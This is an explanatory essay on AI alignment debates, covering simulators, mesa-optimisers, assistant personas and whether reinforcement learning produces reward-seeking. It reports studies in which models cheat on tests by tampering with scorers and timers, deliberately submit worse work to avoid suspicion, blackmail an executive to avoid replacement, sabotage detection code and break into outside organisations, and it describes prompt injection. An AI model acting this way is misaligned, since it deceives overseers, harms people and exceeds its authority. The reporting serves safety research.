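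Part of the disagreement may come from the word "values". Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked. Yudkowsky often meant what people would want if they had learned much more and thought for much longer, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". GPT-4 can report the opinions people hold now, but it can't be relied on to work out what they would conclude after centuries of moral philosophy. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky himself had advised building machines for limited tasks first, and that these need only ordinary judgement. This is a good reply, but only for limited tasks.

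Barnett asked his critics to name something people could do that the coming models couldn't. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should aim for. He didn't expect the model to come up with an idea like extrapolated volition unaided. He admitted this test was only loosely connected to the ability in question, so even a clear result would be weak evidence.

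### Following instructions most of the time

Nobody had to write a function as detailed as Mickey's to make chatbots useful. If someone asks a current model how to get their mother out of a burning building, it tells them to call the fire service. Recent models also couldn't do as well as they do on METR's longer tasks if they regularly misread the instructions. In Yudkowsky's and Soares's stories, the machine fails at simple requests because the requests leave things out. Language models fill in most of what people leave out, which supports Barnett's view.

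Other evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

A model can usually follow instructions and still be too unreliable to release. If it stays within its limits in 99.9% of its actions, and its lapses are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a lapse. At that rate, an agent running all night would probably cause trouble, though a chatbot that answers one question at a time might hardly ever do so.

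The result doesn't settle the older dispute, because the model might have misread its limits, or it might have represented them correctly and crossed them anyway to finish a task. OpenAI could partly separate these explanations by giving a fresh copy of the model the record of each test and asking which steps were unauthorised. If the copy reliably identified them, the model could identify what its owners wanted but didn't always act on it, which is the gap MIRI's writers described. If the copy made the same mistakes, specifying the limits would still be part of the problem, which would count against Barnett.

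One commenter on MIRI's side of the argument accepted in 2023 that language models already care about people's preferences to some extent. He doubted that they still would once developers made them much more powerful and had them work for long periods. He said he would change his mind if developers could, without adding separate filters, make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to his doubt, though it concerns one model and OpenAI caught the problem before release.

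Yudkowsky did revise his views a little. He regarded the success of deep learning as very bad news, because people can't easily tell what a neural network is doing. But he thought it slightly good news that language models might become central to AI, because English sentences that people can read could then become an essential part of how a machine thinks. Bensinger revised his expectation about when machines would learn language. The literal-minded genie also looks like a poor description of the first widely useful AI systems, because their users can state a fairly complicated wish in a sentence.

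Neither man gave up the claim that a machine can represent what people want and aim at something else. Soares has kept to it as well, and the title of his London Futurists podcast interview, *The AI disconnect*, includes the phrase "understanding vs motivation". In 2017 he said the most important part of the problem was being able to look inside a machine and confirm what it was aiming at. Good answers to moral questions can't confirm a model's aims, because a model with quite different aims could give the same answers.

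## Does a text predictor become an agent?

Asking what a model is aiming at assumes that it has aims. That assumption is less obviously true of a base model, the text predictor that exists before developers turn it into a chatbot. If a story has a detective and a burglar, the model writes lines for both, and it writes the burglar's escape or his arrest depending on which fits the story so far. In September 2022 a writer using the name janus argued in a LessWrong essay, "Simulators", that the older literature had no category for such a system.

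### One rule, many characters

Janus compared a trained predictor to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails a history exam and one who passes, so the results are evidence of what each student knows, not of what physics knows. In janus's terms, the network is a *simulator*, a fixed rule for continuing text, and the characters who appear in the text are *simulacra*. These characters can have beliefs, skills and goals, and the simulator can produce two with opposite goals on the same page without having any goals of its own.

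Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Janus adapted it to predictors. A model that predicts well can play agents with any goals and any level of competence, up to the limit of its own ability. Improving the predictor therefore doesn't necessarily make the characters cleverer. If the character is a confused man writing a letter, a better predictor might make his confusion more convincing.

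Janus gave three reasons why safety theorists had concentrated on agents: agents looked dangerous in principle, reinforcement learning seemed the most likely route to AGI, and people would pay for machines that act. Janus thought language models weakened the second and third reasons but not the first.

Janus also asked Andrej Karpathy, who built letter-by-letter text generators in 2015, whether he had wondered at the time what would happen if language modelling really worked one day, and Karpathy said he hadn't. Janus knew of no earlier discussion of that question, apart from a consensus among Wikipedia editors that understanding language was AI-complete. Mahoney had discussed it in 1999, but he was writing about Turing's test rather than safety.

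### Do the old categories fit?

Janus argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was not an agent, an oracle, a genie or a tool. The argument is stronger for some of these categories than for others.

If GPT-3 were an agent that valued accurate prediction, it would have reasons to make text more predictable, improve itself and prevent its own shutdown. It might write "ha ha ha" for ever because each next word would be easy to predict, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent blinded itself. But a base model's predictions can't change the text it is trained on, so training doesn't reward it for making text more predictable.

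Some image generators are trained alongside a second network that tries to tell their pictures from real ones, and the generator earns a better score by fooling it. Janus mentions a generator of this kind that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. It could improve its score by choosing what to draw. A base model can't choose the text it is trained to predict, so janus's claim is well supported here.

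A base model gives likely answers, which may not be the true ones an *oracle* should give. In a conversation full of bad guesses, "Sydney" may be the best prediction of what follows "The capital of Australia is". "Canberra" becomes much more likely after a list of correctly answered questions. One user got the right answer to a question by telling GPT-3 to imitate a much cleverer version of itself. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore poor evidence of what it could have said.

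A *genie*, in Bostrom's terms, carries out a command and waits for the next one. A base model given "Write a poem about trees" may continue with "and underline the adjectives" instead of writing one, because the sentence looks like part of a worksheet. Janus accepted that OpenAI's instruction-following models behaved like genies, but regarded obedience as only one of the patterns a predictor can produce. For someone using a finished chatbot, the label fits fairly well.

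Janus's weakest argument is that GPT-3 wasn't a tool, because he defined a tool as a system optimised for one specific task. A base model does meet Bostrom's broader definition, a system not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom's warning about tools that search through plans is harder to apply to a base model.

### Predicting people and being one

A machine trained on human writing can become cleverer than the cleverest writer, because predicting text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky (2023) explained in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can start with 89 and 97 and multiply them. A predictor sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors, which is much harder for large numbers. Scientists may spend months on an experiment before they write up the results, and the predictor gets a better score if it can guess those results from the description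 of the method.

Likewise, an actress who plays a man by predicting exactly which errors he will make is less error-prone than he is. Yudkowsky concluded that predicting all the text on the Internet is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if systems trained to do it thought like humans.

Some reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted that training can reward more than human ability, but rejected the comparison between predicting text and being a human. They argued that being a human has no natural ceiling either, since nobody predicts perfectly what they will see next, and a person who could would do better at most things. A fair comparison needs a standard of success for each task. Predicting what you will see well enough to get through an ordinary day is much easier than predicting the next word almost perfectly. One reviewer added that the question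 was starting to matter less in practice by 2024, because developers had begun to use a lot of artificial text and other kinds of training.

"Simulators" got a harsher review on LessWrong from someone who thought its core thesis was wrong and had led many people to confident mistakes. The reviewer gave the example of a web page that shows a hash, followed by the text it was calculated from. A hash is a code that a computer can easily calculate from a piece of text but can't easily reverse. The person who made the page already had the text, but a predictor sees the hash first and has to work out the text from it. Simulating that person step by step wouldn't help the predictor do this.

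Defenders replied that janus meant that the text develops step by step, as software adds one token after another, and wasn't describing the network's internal workings. The reviewer answered that much of the essay makes no sense unless it does describe those workings, and thought that a narrower fact, that training scores each token separately, explained more. That is only roughly true, since training also adjusts the network's calculations on early tokens to help with later ones.

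The distinction between network and character still holds despite this criticism, but the comparison with physics explains very little about how the network makes its predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that, at the level where "next-token predictor" describes an AI, it also describes a person, whose brain is always predicting what it will sense next. At other levels, the phrase describes neither very well.

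### Goals inside the network

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described, in "Risks from Learned Optimization", how training might produce a network with a goal of its own. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well, and the network it finds may itself search for actions that serve some objective. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, and the problem of matching its objective to the one used in training *inner alignment*.

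Suppose engineers train a robot to leave mazes where the exit always has a green door. A network that aims for exits and one that aims for green doors earn the same score. If someone later paints a cupboard green, the second network steers the robot into it. The worst case in the 2019 paper is a network that has a different goal from the one its trainers reward, but can work out what they are rewarding and predict that training will end. The best way for it to achieve its own goal is to score well until then.

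"Simulators" doesn't refute the 2019 worry, because janus applied the account only to a predictor whose training had worked as intended. To continue a chess commentary well, a network may need to search for good moves, but it would search on behalf of whichever player is about to move. The worry applies only if the network keeps a single objective when the text changes from chess to a recipe, and ordinary prediction doesn't obviously encourage that.

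A predictor can also produce purposeful behaviour without an inner goal if someone asks it to predict success. Suppose couriers choose at random among three streets. They arrive on time 60% of the time by the first street, 30% by the second and never by the third, so 30% of all trips are on time. A model that predicts which street a courier took, given that the courier was on time, uses this rule:

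P(street | on time) = P(on time | street) × P(street) / P(on time)

For the first street this is 0.6 × ⅓ / 0.3, or about 67%. Software that follows the model's predictions takes the best street twice as often as the couriers did, although the model has learned only from their random choices. Janus cited the Decision Transformer, a system that works on this principle.

The rule has the same safety bound as Taylor's quantilizer. Since P(on time | street) can't exceed 1, no choice becomes more than 1/P(on time) times as likely as it was among the couriers. The rule also has the same weakness as the quantilizer when success is very rare.

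People can also turn a predictor's output into an agent. In a 2022 LessWrong essay, Veedrac imagined someone prompting a powerful model for a way to get a lot of paperclips. The model outputs a short program that repeatedly prompts the same model for the next action and carries it out. If the user runs the program, it pursues paperclips, even though the model itself does not have that goal.

### The assistant

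Base models are awkward to use because they may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In December 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a remedy. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, and put them before the user's question. The base model then continued in the assistant's voice.

RLHF, which Christiano and colleagues had tried on games and simulated robots, made language models answer in the character of an assistant by default. People first wrote sample answers for the network to copy, then ranked answers the network produced. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

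In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that nobody finished writing the assistant character. When Anthropic's researchers invented it, models had no real conversations with such a machine to learn from. The instructions covered how the assistant should treat users but included almost nothing about what it cares about or what its life is like. A network predicting this character must fill in the rest from whatever seems to fit, including science fiction about robots and, later, transcripts of earlier chatbots. If much writing about AI describes machines that secretly turn against their makers, the network may draw on that too.

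Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, agreed with nearly all of this but disagreed with the claim about writing. He imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. He guessed that more discussion of misaligned AI might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, and that post-training, in which developers turn a base model into a product, shifts it by many orders of magnitude more.

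Suppose the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the good character, and alarming text shifts them by two bits, making them even. If post-training then adds 20 bits in favour of the good character, the odds become about a million to 1, instead of about 4 million to 1 without the text. If post-training favours the bad character by 20 bits, the text makes just as little difference. On this view, developers should worry mainly about what they reward.

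Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, doubted that training adds up evidence so neatly. He thought habits from early in training might be hard to remove, so Hubinger's point reduced the worry by half at most. Jan Kulveit suggested that heavy post-training could preserve something unpleasant, such as a character that lives under constant surveillance and is skilled at doublethink.

Janus thought earlier chatbots affect later ones more than essays about AI risk do. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 for insulting and threatening users. If developers penalise a later model for mentioning Sydney, it may learn to hide what it has read, and this habit might spread to other subjects. Janus would prefer to train the model to discuss Sydney openly and explain how the two differ.

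Sam Marks, also at Anthropic, was sceptical that a better story about AI would help much. If developers accidentally reward a model for cheating on programming tests, for example when it writes the expected answers into its code, the model's own behaviour contradicts the story. He thought developers should stop rewarding the cheating, or perhaps tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't count as evidence of bad character.

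Other readers questioned how unusual the gap is. Richard Ngo pointed out that people also start with vague ideas of themselves, such as that they are polite, and work out the details as they grow up. Chris Leong noted that developers now write much more detailed descriptions of how their models should behave. David Krueger thought that nostalgebraist had largely redescribed inner alignment, since training leaves the character underspecified and something unintended fills the gap. He also suspected that some characters make a network more likely to keep playing them. If so, the simulator account becomes less accurate as training continues.

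### What a model learns from text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this disagreement in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text after software had removed most of the text about AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

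The researchers then asked each model questions that described a situation and offered two possible actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles. The researchers wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

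| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results are the better evidence, because a model could do well on the article questions by recalling similar documents. They suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes a base model's assistant choose worse actions, and that adding good examples works much better than removing bad ones. Adding more bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions.

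On a rough comparison with these percentages, Hubinger's guess of a "couple of bits" was about right for the effect of the text. On the article questions, the odds of a misaligned choice are about 1.8 times as high with ordinary text as with the filtered text, a shift of a little under one bit. The documents about well-behaved AI lower the odds by about three bits.

Post-training did much less than Hubinger expected. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, down from 45%, a shift of only about 0.7 bits. With the same post-training and instruction, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. But Tice and colleagues used a fairly light method without reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse by people, not power-seeking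 machines. Hubinger was thinking of the far heavier post-training at large companies.

One result fits his view better. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Learning to recognise bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to train away.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to write the missing character into the training text. They inserted a short first-person comment, averaging about 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. In each comment, the future assistant judges what it has just read by a written set of principles. They then tested the models on unfamiliar dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that someone has faked the trial results for a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug.

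The model trained on comments from the start made misaligned choices about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary one with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. The gap was only about 2 points with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining didn't help with the dilemmas, but it did make the model harder to trick into answering harmful requests. Tice and colleagues had found that adding documents late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, perhaps because their documents described situations much closer to the test.

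The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on post-training the model on answers in the same character's style. Pretraining can apparently create a character that goes unused after post-training. Minder and colleagues think this supports a theory that Marks and others at Anthropic call the persona selection model, in which a network learns many characters during pretraining and post-training builds the assistant from them.

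Evidence from inside networks also supports this. A "persona vector" is a direction in a network's internal numbers, and shifting the numbers along it strengthens or weakens a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions appear within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining and can still steer the finished chatbot. Post-training changes how the traits appear but does not erase the directions.

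Whether a text is about AI also seems to matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents that promoted animal welfare with documents that said AI assistants are naturally compassionate towards animals. The documents about AI made the model noticeably more compassionate.

These studies support nostalgebraist's main point that what people write about AI affects the assistant. But the models were small, and they chose between two written options instead of carrying out a long task. It is unclear how much of the effect would remain after months of reinforcement learning on a much larger model.

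### From answering to acting

Turning a chatbot into an agent takes little extra software. A program gives the model a task and a list of commands it can use, all in plain text. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

Companies began selling such systems widely in 2025. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser, in January, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs programs, in February. That September, Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which people handed its chatbot a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connected their own software to the model, 77% of use followed an automation pattern. METR's long tasks are better evidence of ability, because Anthropic's figures describe its own product and a "whole task" can be as small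 as writing one letter.

Gwern Branwen's prediction that people would turn tools into agents to save time and money therefore looks right. Criminals and spies have the same incentive. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got its help without changing its goals, by telling it that it worked for a security firm and was testing defences.

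It is less clear how far these agents resemble Bostrom's. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, but it lost money. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. A profit maximiser would have made the sale. The model also gave discounts when customers pressed for them. At one point it wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This is easier to explain as a text predictor imitating a human shopkeeper than as a maximiser's mistake.

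Other tests produced behaviour much closer to the old warnings. In June 2025 Anthropic put models in charge of email at an imaginary company. Each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another version, the model stated whether it thought the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was a test. What a model writes about its beliefs may be unreliable, but the difference is hard to explain if the model was only completing a story it recognised as fiction. Blackmail would also harm the executive just as much if the model was only playing a role.

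The goals of language-model agents are often easy to change, because they come partly from the text the agents read. Suppose someone asks an agent to sort their email, and one message contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger. The agent may obey, because it reads its owner's instructions and the stranger's in the same stream of text. OpenAI said in December 2025 that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, was unlikely ever to be completely solved. Omohundro expected an advanced AI to guard its goals against outsiders, but developers are still trying to train language-model agents to do this.

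## Does training by reward produce a machine that seeks reward?

A language-model agent could get its goals from the reinforcement learning that developers use to train it, as well as from the text it reads. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions a program that learns backgammon by improving its estimates of how good each position is. The estimates change with experience, but he wrote that if a reinforcement learning agent has a final goal, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward".

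If he was right, a model that developers reward for useful work will care about the score rather than the work. It may do the work as long as that is the easiest way to score well.

### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner thinks Bostrom confused how a network is trained with what it ends up pursuing. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce one.

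His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, the family that developers use for language models. A network with weights θ gives each possible action a a probability π(a). The network acts, collects a total reward G, and a training program then changes the weights:

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a)

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and α is a small constant. The reward only sets how far the weights move, or reverses the direction if it is negative.

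Suppose a cleaning robot has a single weight θ, and the probability that it sweeps instead of waiting is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The weight starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot sweeps and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of α = 1, the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of sweeping rises to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 73%. In both cases the robot becomes more likely to sweep, but nothing in this calculation gives it a desire for reward.

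If there is also a button that gives a reward of 100, but the robot never presses it, no update makes pressing it more likely. If the robot presses it at random once in a million actions, it will take about a million actions, on average, to find out what the button does. A single press could then change the robot's behaviour a lot, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it.

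Turner expected a more intelligent robot to leave the reward button alone. By then, training would have given it an interest in clean floors, and it could predict that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button and leave the floors dirty. Omohundro had argued that agents protect their present goals, and Turner uses this argument as a reason not to expect wireheading.

Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward, like the green doors on the maze exits. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people care about many other things. We can't tell from this argument which of the possible goals a network will acquire.

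In 2024 Turner called Bostrom's account of reinforcement learning "nonsense". He complained that Bostrom had dismissed as unpromising an approach that later became one of the best ways to make AI systems behave well, and he noted that GPT-4 as people knew it depended on RLHF. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's forecast. But a model that behaves well after RLHF may still have learned to aim at whatever its raters approve of, so GPT-4's good behaviour doesn't establish what it learned to aim at.

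### Machines that plan for reward

Several people on LessWrong replied that Turner was criticising the wrong algorithms. Bostrom's backgammon player estimates future reward and uses the estimates to choose its moves. A planner also has a model of the world and of the reward, and picks the plan with the highest predicted total reward. If a planning robot predicts a reward of 1 for sweeping and 100 for pressing the button, it presses the button at the first opportunity, even if it has never done so before.

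Turner accepts that AIXI would behave this way, but he doesn't think AIXI resembles what real training produces. His critics pointed to DreamerV3, an agent from 2023 that learns a model of its surroundings and trains on the rewards it predicts in simulated futures. They expected developers who wanted more capable agents to build more systems like it. Turner's allies answered that people can always say future algorithms will be different, and that the basic methods had changed little in thirty years.

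Bostrom was therefore right about some designs, though even a planner may not seek reward itself. It plans with a learned model of reward, which may be wrong about anything outside its experience. If the robot has only earned reward from clean floors, its model may predict no reward from the button. It would then plan for clean floors, or for something that usually goes with them.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that if a planner's model of reward is slightly wrong, a better model of the world makes it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. They describe an experiment in which agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Keys were scarce in training, so the agents learned to collect them. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use,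 which showed that they had learned neither to seek reward nor to do the task.

AlphaZero caused a longer argument. One critic said that the whole program aims at reward, because its search would find the move with the best true result if it ran long enough, and the network only makes this faster. Turner answered that it might equally be aiming at winning. We can't tell which from its chess, because AlphaZero gets its reward exactly when it wins, and its search covers only legal moves, so it can't consider changing the record of who won.

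The critics' best point is probably that a simple training rule can produce a complicated learner. Evolution works by little more than trial and error, and it produced people who plan. A policy-gradient update might likewise build a network that contains a planner, and then the form of the update wouldn't reveal the planner's goal.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a true reward optimiser. He had assumed that a network, like a child, would learn about the world long before it learned about its own reward, so other goals would have time to form. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and scheming machines before its reinforcement learning begins. If it already produces reasoning about how to score well, training can reinforce that reasoning from the start.

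### How reinforcement learning returned

For about two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to make models polite and helpful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a similar model, with a description of its training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the training of these newer models extends reinforcement learning to subjects like mathematics and coding, where software can check the result.

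Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and a checker finds that two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. In a simple version of the method, these differences replace G in the update. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely, including the reasoning, which nobody has graded.

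DeepSeek trained one version of its model by reward without first showing it worked examples. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers, partly because it had found that models learn to exploit a reward model trained on human judgements.

Developers then applied the method to agents. In a typical task, the model has to repair a program. It may read files, edit them and run commands hundreds of times before software runs a set of tests, and the reward at the end applies to all of those actions. This is fairly close to what OpenAI wanted from Universe in 2016, except that the agent now starts with a language model's knowledge and so gets some reward early on. It is also much closer to the arrangement Bostrom described than the chatbots of 2022 were.

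### Cheating on tests

The new models soon began to cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating by OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks that METR gave it. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

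METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in these proportions of runs. The first three rows are tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. HCAST is a much larger collection of technical tasks.

| Task or collection | Runs with cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a training script | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Build a system that solves programming puzzles | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Write fast graphics-processor code | 6 of 24 | 25% |
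| All of RE-Bench | 39 of 128 | 30% |
| All of HCAST | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |

The gap between the collections may be so large because the model could read the scoring program on RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and may have led the model to think of it. METR also thought it had probably missed some cases of cheating.

The boat that circled a lagoon for points in *CoastRunners* had no information about what its designers wanted. When METR's staff asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On the training-script task, telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with important research. The people METR paid to do the same tasks could also earn more by scoring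 well, but METR knew of only one case of similar cheating among them.

When someone later repeated the experiment on one task, o3 cheated in all 10 runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction that described the situation in more detail reduced the cheating to 3 of 10 runs. The model sometimes showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so perhaps it treated the task partly as a puzzle in which tricks were fair.

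METR's tests don't give the model any reward, since its weights don't change while it takes them. The cheating must therefore be a habit from training. Turner thinks it is a habit of finding unintended solutions, not a desire for reward. In his terms, o3 would be a reward optimiser only if it pursued the reward number itself and neglected the task. Some readers found this distinction hard to apply. For example, a model that overwrites the timer measuring its program's speed could be described as tampering with the reward or with an instrument that the reward depends on.

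Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) provides some direct evidence on tampering. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his view. The model certainly doesn't look like a machine whose only aim is reward, although it was much weaker than the models of 2026.

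*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which two small models did a task and then graded their own work. When the grade decided the reward, tampering was easy, and the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially when summarising. When the grade no longer affected the reward, the inflation shrank but the models stayed somewhat overconfident. This shows that a reward under the model's control no longer measures anything useful. But the policy-gradient update would make high grades more likely even if the network had no representation of reward, so the result fits Turner's account as well as Bostrom's.

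### What else the cheating teaches

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported what a model learns when its training rewards cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where these tricks worked. One trick made a program stop early with a signal that the tests had passed.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave worse in situations that had little to do with tests. When asked to help write software to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

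When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This is hard to explain if reward simply becomes the model's goal, because the cheating and the reward were the same in both cases and only the instruction differed. It fits better with Turner's view that a reward strengthens whatever produced the action, since a model that cheats with permission may be playing a different kind of character from one that cheats against instructions.

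### Following the grader

A model that cares about its grader (the process that scores its work) is difficult to distinguish from one that does the task for its own sake, because the two usually behave in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

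Both copies then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and ran each copy about 300 times.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
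|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very dishonest or quite honest depending on what it had learned about the grader. This is the best evidence so far for Bostrom's expectation, because the effect grew during reinforcement learning. But the behaviour doesn't meet Turner's definition, because breaking the promise both earned the grader's approval and finished the task.

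Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model seeks reward. The team invented documents about programming style, one of which might say that users prefer single quotation marks while the grader prefers double ones. Either kind works, so a model trying only to finish the task has no reason to follow the grader. Over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Their behaviour changed much less when the documents set users against developers, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everyone's preferences. The shift towards the grader was stronger on some tests than on others.

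The same team also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to exploit particular tests apparently made the model follow graders more generally.

The o3 that customers used had safety training, so these figures don't describe it. OpenAI also lists several newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whose unfinished versions reasoned about graders unprompted. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

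A model might also try to satisfy the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Some researchers who saw o3's reasoning concluded that it sought only a high score on the current task, which they found less worrying than a long-term plan. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagrees and says the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

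In July 2026, during a security test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Attacking an outside company to learn how a scorer works is much closer to the old warnings than steering a boat in circles, though it isn't the same as seizing the reward.

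On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during its own tests, also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. A few years earlier, hardly anyone would have considered reinforcement learning the dangerous part of making a language model.

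### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton think that developers still use reinforcement learning too little. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argue that human writing can't take AI much beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. The rewards would come from measurements of the world. If a user wanted to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's comments would adjust the weight of each.

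Silver and Sutton complain that language models led researchers to neglect value estimates, exploration and models of the world, and they want all three back. An agent with all three would be much more like the one in Bostrom's book than o3 is, so Turner's argument about simple policy-gradient methods would be less reassuring.

They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene in what such agents do, but are fairly confident about safety. They argue that if an agent's reward turns out to be wrong, people can show they are unhappy and the reward can adapt, so a machine that makes paperclips would change course long before it used up the Earth. They also think the time real experiments take would slow dangerous progress.

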